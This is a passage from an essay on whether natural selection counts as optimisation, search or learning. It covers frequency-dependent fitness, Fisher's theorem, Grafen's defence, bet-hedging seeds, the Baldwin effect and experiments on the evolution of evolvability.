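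The equation also leaves out half of a search, because it compares existing candidates but cannot produce new ones. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, just as a hypothesis with zero probability never recovers. Mutation produces new types, but the simple identity no longer holds once it is included. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2025) restores a looser match by pairing mutation with the "prediction" step in tracking. A radar program that follows an aircraft widens its estimate between sweeps, since the aircraft will have moved, and narrows it at the next echo. The program can also shift its estimate along the aircraft's course, whereas mutation spreads a population out without any information about where conditions are heading. Pairing mutation with a step called "prediction" therefore doesn't show that evolution has foresight.

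Natural selection also differs from Bayesian updating in that a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, while the support that evidence gives a hypothesis does not depend on how probable the other hypotheses were. Harper therefore treats Bayesian updating as a special case of the replicator equation.

### Whether there is a hill to climb

Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape, with selection pushing a population uphill. This picture fits the moths, but not a wood where trees compete for light. Suppose that a tall tree always leaves one seedling more than a short tree in the same wood, but also shades its neighbours. If p is the share of tall trees, a short tree leaves 10 − 6p seedlings and a tall one leaves 11 − 6p. Selection favours tall trees at every value of p, but as they spread, the mean number of seedlings per tree falls steadily, from 10 when all the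 trees are short to 5 when all are tall.

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), the philosopher Jonathan Birch concludes from half a century of models of natural selection that mean fitness does not reliably increase when an organism's fitness depends on what others do. In some models, the population settles where its mean fitness is lowest.

In 1930 the statistician R. A. Fisher claimed that mean fitness rises at a rate equal to its genetic variance, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. One interpretation makes the theorem exactly true by counting only part of the change in mean fitness. Suppose half the trees in a wood are tall, and short trees leave 7 seedlings while tall ones leave 8. One generation of selection raises the share of tall trees to 53.3%. If the seedling numbers stayed at 7 and 8, the mean would rise from 7.5 to 7.53, and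 the theorem describes this partial change. But the extra shade from the taller wood reduces each tree's output by 0.2 seedlings, so the mean falls to 7.33. The philosopher Samir Okasha proposed that the partial change is the effect of selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that selection cannot act in a constant environment if its action changes that environment. In this wood, selection causes both the gain from having more tall trees and the loss from shade, so there is no good reason to credit it only with the gain.

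Inheritance can also undo what selection has achieved. People carry two copies of most genes and pass on one at random. Where malaria is common, people with one sickle-cell copy and one normal copy do best, since people with two normal copies are left exposed to malaria and those with two sickle-cell copies have severe anaemia. If everyone had one of each, the population would be as fit as these genes allow, but only half of their children would have the same combination. In a model of two interacting genes that Patrick Moran published in 1964, mean fitness keeps falling, although no individual's fitness depends on how common any gene is.

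The landscape may also move. In the models of *Novel models of trait evolution via an expansion of Lande's fitness function* (2026), the best value of a trait is an average of its best values for survival and for reproduction, weighted by how strongly selection acts on each. Suppose an animal survives best at a length of 10 centimetres and reproduces best at 20. If the two count equally, the peak is at 15 centimetres. If survival comes to count three times as much as reproduction, the peak moves to 12.5, although neither target has changed.

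Natural selection can still be an optimiser when fitness peaks move, just as a person walking up a shifting sand dune is still climbing. When conditions stay stable for long enough, the optimiser view can even give precise results. *Natural Selection in the Wake of Catastrophe* (2026) used fitness landscapes that researchers had measured in *E. coli* after giving the bacteria antibiotics. The average traits of the recovering population followed the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm rather than the steepest path uphill. Engineers use this algorithm to fit curves to data.

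Natural selection is hard to describe as optimisation when competition is cyclic. Some *E. coli* produce a toxin that kills sensitive strains. Resistant strains survive the toxin and outgrow the strains that use resources to make it. Where there is no toxin, sensitive strains outgrow resistant ones because resistance slows growth. A fixed fitness function would have to score toxin-makers above sensitive bacteria, sensitive bacteria above resistant ones, and resistant ones above toxin-makers, which is impossible. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky accepts that a system going round such a cycle is not optimising. A commenter replied that a prisoner who chooses food, then water, then a book has consistent preferences. That is true of the prisoner, who is no longer hungry after eating, but no need is met when one strain of bacteria replaces another.

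One could try scoring whole mixtures of types. Harper proves that if there is a stable mixture, one that resists invasion by small numbers of mutants, then selection always brings a nearby population closer to it, by a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. So selection can steadily reduce a quantity even when an organism's fitness depends on others. But calculating that quantity requires knowing the stable mixture, and reducing it does not necessarily make any organism better off. In the simplest model of cyclic competition, there is no stable mixture of this kind, and each type's share of the population rises and falls forever.

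### Grafen's defence

The biologist Alan Grafen defends fitness maximisation by applying it to individuals rather than populations. On his view, selection leads organisms to behave as if they were trying to maximise their own fitness. The wood full of tall trees shows why this is attractive. Mean fitness is as low as possible, but each tree's height is the best one given its neighbours, since a short tree there would leave 4 seedlings instead of 5.

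Grafen proved four links between changes in gene frequencies and an optimisation problem, which consists of a set of possible traits and a quantity to maximise. If every organism has the best available trait, selection has nothing to act on and no other available trait could spread. The converse also holds. If all organisms fall equally short of the best, selection has nothing to act on, but a better trait would spread if it appeared. If organisms differ in fitness, each gene's frequency changes according to how strongly the gene is associated with fitness. Grafen concluded that there is "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization".

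The proofs assume that there is no mutation and that all organisms face the same problem. Grafen's original 2002 version also excluded social behaviour. A later version includes it through inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. Neither version allows fitness to depend on how common a trait is, so neither covers the trees. Andy Gardner and John Welch suggested counting the rest of the population as part of each organism's environment. That covers the trees, but the optimum can then change whenever the population does.

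Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they establish maximisation. A population in which everyone has one sickle-cell copy satisfies the first link perfectly, since everyone has the best available trait, but that is no longer true in the next generation. The links also hold throughout cyclic competition, where the fitter strain spreads at every stage, as the theory requires, but the population gets no closer to an optimum. This objection seems to refute the claim that the links alone justify expecting something close to maximisation.

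Peter Hammerstein offered a different defence, comparing a population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The sickle-cell balance would be a temporary stop, because a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia could upset the balance. At the final stop, each organism does the best it can given what the others do. But a population gets there only if the right mutations occur and conditions stay the same for long enough, and no theorem can guarantee either.

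Birch therefore argues that maximisation has to be established case by case. If a trait is close to the best available, the conditions for maximisation probably held while it was evolving, and biologists can look for evidence that they did. Ecologists can still use models that assume optimal behaviour, but they can't assume that such models must apply.

Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) separates two ideas. One treats the organism as an agent with goals, which makes sense only if its traits serve a common purpose. The other treats natural selection as the agent, a "mother nature" who picks the best variants. Grafen's argument concerns the organism, so even if it succeeded, it would not show that selection itself pursues a goal. Selection would have to pursue one for a definition of intelligence to count evolution as an intelligent search.

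### Seeds in a desert

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* says that Darwin's explanation of adaptation depends on what "fitness" means. Iacovacci lists ten definitions. Preparing for the future can count as an advantage under one definition and a waste under another.

Suppose a desert plant lives for one season. Half of all years are wet, in no predictable order. A seed that sprouts in a wet year leaves 4 seeds, and one that sprouts in a dry year leaves none. A dormant seed survives either way and can sprout later. If g is the share of seeds that sprout each year, a wet year multiplies the number of seeds by 4g + (1 − g) = 1 + 3g, and a dry year multiplies it by 1 − g.

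The expected factor for next year is the average of these two, or 1 + g. It is highest, at 2, when every seed sprouts. But a lineage whose seeds all sprout dies out in its first dry year.

Over many years the factors multiply, so a lineage's typical growth depends on their geometric mean, √((1 + 3g)(1 − g)). This is highest when one third of the seeds sprout. A wet year then doubles the number of seeds and a dry year cuts it by a third, so the lineage typically grows by about 15% a year.

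| Share that sprouts | Wet year | Dry year | Expected factor next year | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 1 | × 1 | 1 | 0% |
| One third | × 2 | × 0.67 | 1.33 | 15% |
| Half | × 2.5 | × 0.5 | 1.5 | 12% |
| Two thirds | × 3 | × 0.33 | 1.67 | 0% |
| All | × 4 | × 0 | 2 | Extinction |

For the same plant in the same weather, dormancy is a defect if fitness means the expected number of seeds next year, but a sensible preparation for drought if fitness means long-run growth.

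A longer horizon alone does not remove the conflict. Adding up rewards over 17 days was enough to make storing part of its food the better policy for the squirrel. Here, the expected number of seeds after ten years is (1 + g)^10 times the starting number, which is still highest when all of them sprout. The expected increase is then 1,024-fold, which combines a 1 in 1,024 chance of growing about a millionfold with a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of extinction. To favour dormancy, the objective function needs a different kind of average as well as a long horizon.

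The conflict exists because all the seeds share the same weather. If each seed had an independent chance of rain, a large lineage could sprout every seed and reliably double each year.

Selection can arrive at the one-third policy without forecasting anything. Suppose several lineages inherit different shares and live through twenty years, ten of them wet. The lineage that sprouts a third of its seeds grows about 18-fold, the one that sprouts half grows about 9-fold, and the one that sprouts them all dies out. Biologists call this policy bet-hedging, because it gives up some expected offspring to avoid a disaster. It is anticipation without foresight, since no seed represents the drought. If seeds could predict wet years and sprout only then, their lineage would double every year on average, instead of growing by 15%.

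Selection may also fail to find the hedge. After three wet years in a row, the lineage that sprouts every seed has grown 64-fold and the hedgers only 8-fold. If the desert has little room, the faster-growing lineage could crowd out the hedgers before the first drought.

The best share of seeds to sprout is (4p − 1) ÷ 3, where p is the share of wet years, as long as p is more than a quarter. A botanist who found a well-adapted lineage sprouting a third of its seeds could therefore infer that about half the years had been wet, much as an outsider could infer the lift's probability from the robot's turns. But the share that sprouts reflects the past climate. If three quarters of the years became wet, the best share would rise to two thirds, while the old lineage would go on sprouting a third until some variant overtook it.

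The seeds fit the Bayesian picture well, because a lineage multiplies its yearly growth factors just as a Bayesian multiplies the support that successive pieces of evidence give to a hypothesis. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* concludes that selection can drive a population to the peaks of its long-run fitness function while reducing its diversity. *Redefining Fitness* (2025), which identifies fitness with the likelihood in Bayes' theorem, also has to average over events in the environment. Biologists can choose the quantity that selection maximises here before seeing the result, by checking whether the seeds share the same weather. A critic could fairly object if they instead waited to see which quantity won and then announced that selection maximises it.

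### Learning and the needle in the haystack

Among the desert seeds, every improvement in the share that sprouts brings some benefit. Selection has a much harder task when a set of genes is useless until it is complete. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) uses a simulation to show how learning can help. The simulated organisms have brains with 20 possible connections, and one gene controls each connection. Only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible wirings is useful. Having 19 correct connections is no better than having none, as with the six-dial lock without a display.

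The simulation gives each gene three possible forms. A 1 makes the connection, which is always correct, and a 0 leaves it out, which is always wrong. A question mark leaves the connection to learning. During its life, each organism tries up to 1,000 random settings of its question marks and stops if it hits on the right wiring. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias* (1996), gives the formula for its fitness after i tries:

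fitness = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i) ÷ 1,000

An organism born with the right wiring scores 20, one that finds it on the 500th try scores 10.5, and one that never finds it scores 1. Offspring inherit their parents' genes, including the question marks, but nothing the parents learned.

The first generation has 1,000 organisms. On average, half their genes are question marks, a quarter are 1s and a quarter are 0s. Only about three of the thousand have no 0s, and the rest can never succeed. An organism with ten 1s and ten question marks has 1,024 settings to choose from, so 1,000 tries give it a 62% chance of finding the right one. With eleven 1s it would need half as many tries on average and would tend to leave more offspring. Learning thus makes a partly correct answer better than a wrong one, as the lock's display did.

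In the simulation, the 0s disappeared within about 20 generations. After 50 generations, about 55% of the genes were 1s and 45% were still question marks. Hinton and Nowlan explain that selection puts little pressure on the last few question marks, because individuals can learn them in a few tries. Turney reports that in a run of 500 generations the question marks became rarer but never vanished.

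Fifty generations of 1,000 organisms make 50,000 genotypes, far fewer than the million or so possible ones. But each organism could make up to 1,000 tries, so the population may have made tens of millions. Learning replaced births with tries inside a brain, which are much quicker and take less energy, but it did not reduce the number of tries. A search efficiency (K) for this population would therefore depend heavily on whether one counted organisms or tries.

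Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that it could hardly succeed even if the right genotype appeared, because mating would break the genotype up and leave it with fewer than one good descendant on average. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, found a mistake in this argument. When the right genotype mates with a random partner, the offspring has about a 1 in 19 chance of having the right genotype too. But the right genotype is 20 times as fit as the others, so it has 20/19 good descendants on average, slightly more than one. When they ran the simulation without learning, 14 of 100 populations of 1,000 organisms solved the problem within 150 generations. With about 10,000 organisms, success was almost certain.

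They also showed that the advantage of learning depends on choosing favourable numbers for the simulation. With 30 genes and still only 1,000 tries, a learning population would need more than 1,000 generations. So learning can speed up selection considerably, but the original simulation exaggerated the difference. The process is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, and Santos and colleagues knew of no clear evidence that it had occurred in nature.

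Cooperation, like learning, can reward a partial answer. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, put organisms that could not learn into random groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the right form. The average number of right genes per organism rose quickly to 16 and then slowly towards 20. At 16, a group already had a 97% chance of success, so the last four could add little.

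### What "search" adds

One way to test whether the word "search" adds anything is to describe each case using only variation and selection. Such a description leaves nothing out for the seeds or for the birds that fly south before the frost.

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, by contrast, a complete record of which organisms lived and how many offspring they had would not explain why populations without learning usually fail. The explanation depends on genotypes that mostly never existed, and on the lack of any benefit from being close to the right one. Describing selection as search leads us to consider the whole space of possibilities, and to ask how rare the good candidates are and whether a series of small improvements leads to them. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) notes that computer scientists interested in search problems have studied the speed of adaptation. One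 of them, Artem Kaznatcheev, showed in 2019 that on some landscapes a population cannot reach even a local peak in any realistic time, which no one would expect from the idea of variation and selection alone.

The word "search" is more misleading about the searcher. A thief at a lock knows what an open lock is, can write down the best code so far, and stops when the lock opens. A population has no description of a goal and can lose its best genotype through chance or mating, and selection can leave every member worse off. Campbell's argument still holds, because it requires only blind trials and a way of keeping the successful ones. But natural selection does not search in the sense that would amount to foresight. Desert plants, for example, have dormant seeds because droughts wiped out the lineages that had none.

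## How selection can prepare a lineage for future environments

Dormant seeds help a lineage survive a drought because they are already in the ground when it starts. A lineage could also prepare for change less directly, if its mutations were more likely than chance to be useful in the new conditions. Biologists call the capacity to produce useful heritable variation evolvability, and lineages seem to differ in it. Nearly all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, however long their necks are. The number varies widely among birds, which allowed flamingos to evolve long, flexible necks. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, report one proposed explanation, that mutations changing the number in mammals also cause damage elsewhere in the body.

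Selection favours whatever works now, so it is hard to see how it could improve evolvability. Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory*, describe this as a paradox. Selection cannot favour a structure for benefits it has not yet produced, and favouring it for benefits it has already produced does not prepare a lineage for anything new. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, ask whether natural selection can produce adaptations for an environment it has not yet encountered, and report that the conventional answer is "it cannot".

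Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, proposed using learning theory to explain how evolution could prepare a lineage for future environments without foresight. A child who has seen a few dogs can recognise a dog of an unfamiliar breed because it has enough in common with the others. Similarly, if new environments have something in common with old ones, past selection might shape the way organisms develop so that their mutations tend to suit the next environment too.

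### Links between traits

*Why evolution may be smarter than we thought* (Watson, 2016) gives the example of an animal that would do better if it were taller. If its front and hind legs vary independently, it needs several mutations, and an animal with only some of them may be worse off than one with none. If development links the legs, one mutation can lengthen all four. Being able to swap two dials helped the climber stuck on the jammed lock in the same way. Development determines which bodies are one mutation away, so a change in development can give a lineage a way off a local peak.

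Selection can build such a link by acting only on present fitness. Suppose long legs count as +1 and short legs as −1, and a regulatory link between genes adds b times the state of the front legs to the hind legs. On a plain that favours long legs, a positive b helps lengthen the hind legs, so animals with a slightly stronger link do slightly better. In a forest that favours short legs, the front legs are at −1, so the same positive b helps shorten the hind legs, and a stronger link is again an advantage. Each move between plain and forest reverses the leg lengths, but b grows in both places because both favour matching legs. The link therefore records how the two traits go together. If the environments favoured mismatched legs as often as matching ones, the gains and losses would cancel and b would stay near zero.

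A genome with one gene for each trait cannot keep a record of past environments, because each new environment overwrites the effects of the last. A network of genes that regulate one another can keep this record in the links between genes. Kounios and colleagues describe the effect of selection on these links as formally equivalent to the way some neural networks learn by adjusting the connections between neurons.

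The simulated organisms had 100 genes and 100 traits, and they evolved on a landscape with many peaks. With one gene per trait, evolution got stuck and missed the best bodies in all 1,000 attempts. With a gene network that had already evolved for a long time on the same landscape, evolution reached the best bodies from all 1,000 random starting points. This worked because every peak arose from the same set of interactions between pairs of traits, so the mediocre peaks held information about the best ones. They would not if the landscape's scores had no pattern. The landscape also stayed the same throughout, so the simulation shows a lineage getting better at finding new bodies, but not preparing for a new environment.

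### Goals that share parts

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, did change the environment. In one of their two models, the organisms are logic circuits that take four inputs, x, y, w and z, each of them 0 or 1, and give one output. A circuit's fitness is the share of the 16 possible inputs for which its output is right. One of the goals was:

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ, and OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Some populations had this goal throughout. For others, the goal changed every 20 generations, when one XOR became EQ, which gives 1 if its two inputs are the same, or one EQ changed back to XOR. Each change reverses the right answer for 8 of the 16 input combinations but keeps the problem's structure. In the second model, the organisms are RNA molecules that have to fold into something like a clover leaf. There, the goal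 changed by replacing one of the folded loops with an open one, or the reverse.

After a few thousand generations, populations that had evolved under changing goals could adapt to each familiar goal with one or two mutations, often within a single generation. Populations that had evolved under a fixed goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations. Circuits evolved under changing goals had a separate part for each piece of the problem, and a few positions in the genome could switch a part from XOR to EQ.

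The results so far show only memory, so Parter and colleagues set goals that neither group had met and put the two groups in competition, starting with equal numbers. If history made no difference, each group would take over in about half the runs. When the goal combined familiar parts in a new way, such as (x EQ y) OR (w EQ z), descendants of the populations with changing goals took over in about 75% of runs with circuits and 68% with RNA. When one part was new, such as an AND in place of an XOR, they took over in about 70% of runs with circuits but had no significant advantage with RNA. When the goal was a random function of the four inputs, the advantage disappeared.

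The circuits also lost their preparation easily. When the goal stopped changing and selection favoured smaller circuits even slightly, the preparation decayed within a few tens of generations, much as bacteria that lived on lactose alone stopped preparing for maltose. Prepared circuits usually contain more gates than the current goal requires, so smaller circuits replace them in a constant environment.

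How far this applies to nature depends on whether real environments share parts. Parter and colleagues argue that they do, since an animal in any new habitat still has to digest food, avoid predators and reproduce. That is plausible, but in the simulations the researchers chose the parts and made them recur.

### Remembering too much

Even when environments share parts, a lineage can adapt to some of them in a way that doesn't prepare it for others. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated insect-like creatures with four body parts, such as a tail and a pair of front wings. Each part had two useful forms, for example present and absent, giving 16 useful bodies. They set aside each body's exact opposite, leaving a family of eight. The environment favoured three of these in turn, and the researchers tested whether the creatures' gene networks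 would come to produce the other five as well.

The outcome depended on how fast the environment changed.

| Generations between changes | Bodies that the gene network came to produce |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise that matched none of the three |
| 40,000 | All three and, less often, three new members of the family |
| 2 million | The first two |
| 4 million | Only the first |

No rate of change led to the whole family. At intermediate rates, the networks overfitted, meaning they learned accidental features of the examples along with the real pattern. With only three examples, such accidents are unavoidable. The tail and the front wings are both present or both absent in exactly half of the family's eight bodies, but three bodies cannot be split evenly, so the two parts must either match in most of them or differ in most of them. A network that records which traits go together will then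 record a link between tail and wings that does not exist in the full family.

Kouvaris and colleagues tried remedies that engineers use against overfitting in machine learning. One was noise, a small random disturbance to the favoured body in each generation. The others put a cost on the connections in the gene network:

fitness = closeness to the favoured body − λ × cost of connections

Here λ sets how much the cost matters. The cost of a connection was the square of its strength in one version and its strength in the other.

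Noise and the squared penalty helped a little. The plain penalty worked perfectly, and the networks came to produce all eight bodies, including one that no other treatment could produce. The squared penalty was less effective because it barely falls when a faint link weakens further, so links that reflect accidents can persist. The plain penalty falls as much when a faint link weakens as when a strong link weakens by the same amount, so a link disappears unless it brings a steady benefit. Links within a part helped in all three environments, while a link between tail and wings that helped in two of them did harm in the third.

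The timing of the damage also matched what would be expected from machine learning. Without a remedy, the creatures' fit to unfamiliar environments improved at first and then got worse, while their fit to the three familiar ones kept improving. Noise delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

These results resolve the paradox, at least in a simulation. The model accepts a mutation only if it raises fitness immediately. A mutation that removes a misleading link spreads because the link reduces current fitness, and removing it prepares the lineage for other environments as a side effect. But the model's settings are favourable. The links change much more slowly than the traits they influence, the four parts are independent, and the researchers tuned λ. The plain penalty on links gave perfect results when λ was 0.22, but at 0.4 it was so heavy that the networks learned nothing.

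A population can also get some protection from overfitting without a cost on connections. In a model by Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, each individual in each generation meets surroundings picked at random from the same collection, much as different antibodies in one body meet different antigens. Genotypes that do brilliantly in some surroundings and badly in others are then more exposed to chance. By the researchers' approximation, a population of N such individuals fluctuates like one of

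N ÷ (1 + V ÷ f²)

where f is a genotype's mean fitness and V is the variance of its fitness across surroundings. If its fitness is 2 in half of them and 0.2 in the rest, 128 individuals fluctuate like 77, so chance is more likely to displace them. In simulations with 128 individuals, generalists with a slightly lower mean fitness became more common than they were when everyone lived in averaged surroundings. The bias should fade in large populations, because good and bad luck average out when individuals do not all share the same weather.

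### Whether complexity helps

Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, draws almost the opposite lesson from machine learning. Frank's example of generalising is an animal that recognises snakes in general, not only the exact outline of a rattlesnake. According to classical statistics, a system with too many adjustable parameters memorises its training examples. Its errors on new cases fall as it gains parameters, then rise, and peak when it has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. In recent years, researchers have found that the errors often fall again as more parameters are added, a pattern called double descent. A very large system can fit the examples in many ways, and training tends to find the simpler ones, which occupy more of the space of possible settings.

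Frank concludes that gene networks with more connections should generalise better, so yeast should generalise better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than yeast. Since errors can also rise and then fall as training continues, old circuits should generalise better than recent ones. The article contains no new data, and its predictions will be hard to test fairly because the test environments would have to be equally new to a bacterium and a mouse.

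Frank's view that biology does not penalise complexity strongly conflicts fairly directly with the findings of Kouvaris and colleagues, who got the best results by penalising connections. Their simulation gives Frank's view little support. Each body had four parts with four traits each, so the network had 256 possible connections between the 16 traits, but the three bodies supplied only 48 trait values to fit. The network had far more parameters than data and still overfitted when connections were not penalised. Frank could answer that the errors would have fallen again in a larger or longer simulation. Someone could test that on a computer much sooner than anyone could compare bacteria with mice.

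### Bacteria that had to keep changing

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, tested the evolution of evolvability in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which comes in two forms. Mat-formers produce cellulose and float as a mat on the surface of a broth, while non-formers produce no cellulose. In an unshaken tube, each form creates conditions that favour the other. Non-formers can live in a mat without making it, but they also use up the oxygen in the broth, which favours any mutant that can form a mat at the surface.

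The researchers started each tube with a single form. They gave mat-formers six days to produce non-formers, and non-formers three days to produce mat-formers. They then spread a sample on a plate, where the two forms make colonies that look different, and started the next tube from one colony of the required form. Because one colony founded each tube, the next switch always needed a new mutation. If a plate had no colony of the required form, that lineage was extinct, and a randomly chosen surviving lineage took its place. The experiment lasted three years and used four populations of eight lineages each.

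One population died out at the 48th transition. In two others, lineages that had lost a DNA repair gene took over, and the loss raised the mutation rate across the whole genome about 300-fold in one and 350-fold in the other. In the fourth, the general mutation rate did not change, but a single lineage evolved a much more specific solution.

This fourth population went through 80 transitions, and the researchers identified 548 mutational events in 84 genes. At first, the switches came from mutations in many different genes. Many of these were hard to reverse, since a cell that has lost its machinery for making cellulose may never get it back. Over time, mutations in one regulatory gene came to dominate, accounting for 306 of 520 switches. In 186 of those, the cell had gained or lost copies of the same seven letters of DNA, GGTGCCC. As this kind of mutation became common, the extinction rate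 fell from 26% to 10% per transition. If those rates applied independently each time, a lineage's chance of surviving ten transitions would rise from about 5% to 35%.

The seven letters work as a switch because cells read genes in groups of three letters. An extra copy of the seven near the start of the gene shifts all the groups that follow, so the cell can no longer make a working protein. That protein normally breaks down a signal that turns on cellulose production. Without it, the signal builds up and the cell becomes a mat-former. Losing the extra copy restores the protein and turns the cell back into a non-former. Gaining two more copies does the same, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three.

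Extra copies arise when DNA strands slip while a cell is copying them. The original gene contains the sequence GGTGCCCGGTG, in which GGTG occurs twice. The two strands can separate and rejoin out of place, pairing one GGTG with the wrong partner, and the cell then copies the stretch between them twice. Each extra copy creates more opportunities to slip. With one extra copy, this kind of mutation in the gene was several hundred times as frequent as in the ancestor, and with five it was about 10,000 times as frequent.

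Before the successful lineage spread, the gene and the DNA just before it had collected 24 mutations, each of which had switched the cell from one form to the other. Some damaged the protein, and others compensated by making the cell read the gene more often, until it read the gene about 30 times as often as the ancestor did. Frequent reading makes slips more likely. Selection had favoured each mutation for its immediate effect on the cell, and together they made the gene easy to switch.

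A follow-up experiment showed that the switching mechanism itself could adapt when lineages had less time to switch. The researchers founded 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy, cut the population size by a factor of 30, and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the copy, and all of those went extinct at the second. The survivors descended from lineages that had added copies instead. After ten transitions, they had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

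Fast switching brought another benefit that nobody had selected for. In the six-day phase, 21% of switches through the repeat came with a further mutation elsewhere in the genome, compared with 6% of other switches. Several of these mutations improved the cells' growth. A lineage that switches early has more of the six days left to adapt to the rest of its environment.

### Whether this is foresight

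Barnett and colleagues write that mutation in the successful lineage "appears to anticipate" environmental change. In one sense it does, because the cells in each tube carry a feature that suits the next tube. But each slip of the repeat is as undirected as any other mutation. Past selection has changed how often mutations of this kind occur, without making them more frequent when they would help. If the researchers had stopped alternating the two conditions, the gene would have kept producing cells of the wrong form.

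This was possible because the same two conditions kept returning, which made the past an excellent guide to the future, and because selection acted on whole lineages as well as on cells. Within a tube, the fastest-growing cells outcompete the rest, whatever their descendants may need next. But when a lineage failed to switch, a more reliable one replaced it, so the ability to switch could spread. Without these replacements, all four populations would have gone extinct early.

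The populations with damaged DNA repair also became better at surviving the environmental changes, but a higher mutation rate throughout the genome contains almost no information about which changes are coming, because it speeds up useful and harmful mutations alike. The repeat contains a good deal of information, because it speeds up one reversible mutation in one gene, the one the lineage had needed dozens of times before. However, only one population in four evolved the repeat.

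In Watson's view, evolution is intelligent in that it evolves connections that solve new problems "without looking ahead".

### How often this happens in nature

Barnett and colleagues concede that their regime was "contrived" and that such strict conditions are probably limited in nature. One general reason to think so is that a mutation that changes only evolvability has no effect on its carrier's fitness, as Wagner (2022) explains in *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second‐order selection*. Such a mutation can spread only through the later mutations it helps to bring about, and these are rare.

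A gene that raises the mutation rate, for instance, spreads by staying in the same genome as a beneficial mutation that it has caused. Sexual reproduction can separate the two. Even in bacteria the advantage is usually brief, because most new mutations are harmful once a population has adapted to its surroundings. In the experiment the advantage lasted because every transition made the cells badly adapted again. Selection can favour genes for making an organism more tolerant of mutations only if the population size multiplied by the rate of neutral mutations is greater than 1, which rules out many plants and animals.

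Barnett and colleagues reply that some lineages do evolve under conditions like those in their experiment. A bacterium that infects an animal faces an immune system that learns to recognise it, and only a few cells may get through to the next host. Lineages that cannot keep changing their surface die out. The genomes of such bacteria contain many contingency loci, which are genes that switch on and off when their short repeats gain or lose copies. This is good evidence that the laboratory result has natural counterparts, but these bacteria have huge populations and face the same problem repeatedly. Sex is also less likely to separate a repeat from the gene it switches when the repeat lies inside that gene.

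Another reply is that selection need not act on evolvability. Wagner describes an experiment with a protein that glows yellow. In the first phase, some populations of the protein evolved under strong selection, with only the brightest 20% of cells surviving each round, and others under weak selection or none. All of them then had to evolve a green glow. The strongly selected populations became green faster and glowed more brightly. Strong selection had favoured mutations that helped the protein fold properly, which made it both brighter and better able to withstand further mutations. More than 75% of these mutations' benefit for evolving the green glow came from that tolerance, so Wagner argues that the gain in evolvability was more than a by-product of greater brightness. Still, no cell in the first phase gained anything from being able to turn green, and the protein was prepared for that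 change only by being more robust in general.

In the simulations by Kouvaris and colleagues, evolvability also improves without selection between lineages. If gene networks in nature work as the simulated ones do, evolvability could improve in ordinary populations of plants and animals, but the evidence for that is still thin. Pélabon and colleagues report that comparing gene networks between species has revealed a lot about how large changes in body form arise, but has so far given limited insight into how developmental processes themselves evolve under natural selection.

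### What a lineage can anticipate

A lineage and an individual with an internal model can both draw only on information from the past, but they differ in which changes they can prepare for.

| Change | Lineage shaped by past selection | Individual with an internal model |
|---|---|---|
| The same change, many times over | Can prepare well, as the bacteria with the repeat did | Can prepare, but an instinct may do as well for less effort |
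| Familiar parts in a new combination | Has an advantage in simulations if development keeps the parts separate | Can work out the result from what it knows about each part |
| One new part in a familiar arrangement | Had an advantage with circuits but not with RNA | Can prepare if it has evidence of what the new part does |
| A wholly new event, met once | Survives only if it happens to have suitable variants | Can prepare if there is some warning and it understands what the warning implies |

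The idea of evolution as learning adds most in the second row. Desert seeds, and bacteria that switch on genes for the next sugar, prepare for something their ancestors met. The circuits, however, had an advantage with goals that no ancestor had faced, and the simulated insects came to produce bodies that no environment had yet favoured. This is generalisation in the same sense as the child's generalisation about dogs. To explain it, one has to know not only which variants survived but also what the environments had in common and whether the organisms' development could record it.

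The difference in the last row comes from the kind of evidence the squirrel and the lineage can each use. When loggers come for the first time, the squirrel that works things out can react as soon as the oaks start to fall. The lineage can use the sight of falling trees only through its squirrels. Its own evidence is which squirrels survive, and that arrives the following spring. If some squirrels happen to like beech nuts, the lineage will recover, but it would have had those variants whether or not the loggers came.

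An internal model can fail here as well. A squirrel that has never learned that acorns come from oaks gains nothing from watching the trees fall. But mistakes made within a model do little harm, while selection improves a lineage only through actual deaths and failures, which some of the lineage has to survive. For example, the bacteria that died out at the 48th transition had already survived 47 others.

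## Possibilities that cannot be listed in advance

An observer could have listed in advance the options open to the lineages and squirrels discussed so far, such as a stronger link between front and hind legs or a store of beech nuts. Some critics think such examples leave out what matters most, which is that evolution and intelligence create new options. In their view, a definition that begins with a possibility space and an objective function takes for granted what intelligence has to supply.

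### Lungs, swim bladders and worms

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, make this case for evolution by comparing it with physics. To predict the path of a billiard ball, a physicist first defines a phase space, the set of all states the ball could be in. The laws of motion then pick out one path through that space. In outline, the argument is as follows:

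1. Laws of motion require a phase space that one can define before the motion starts.
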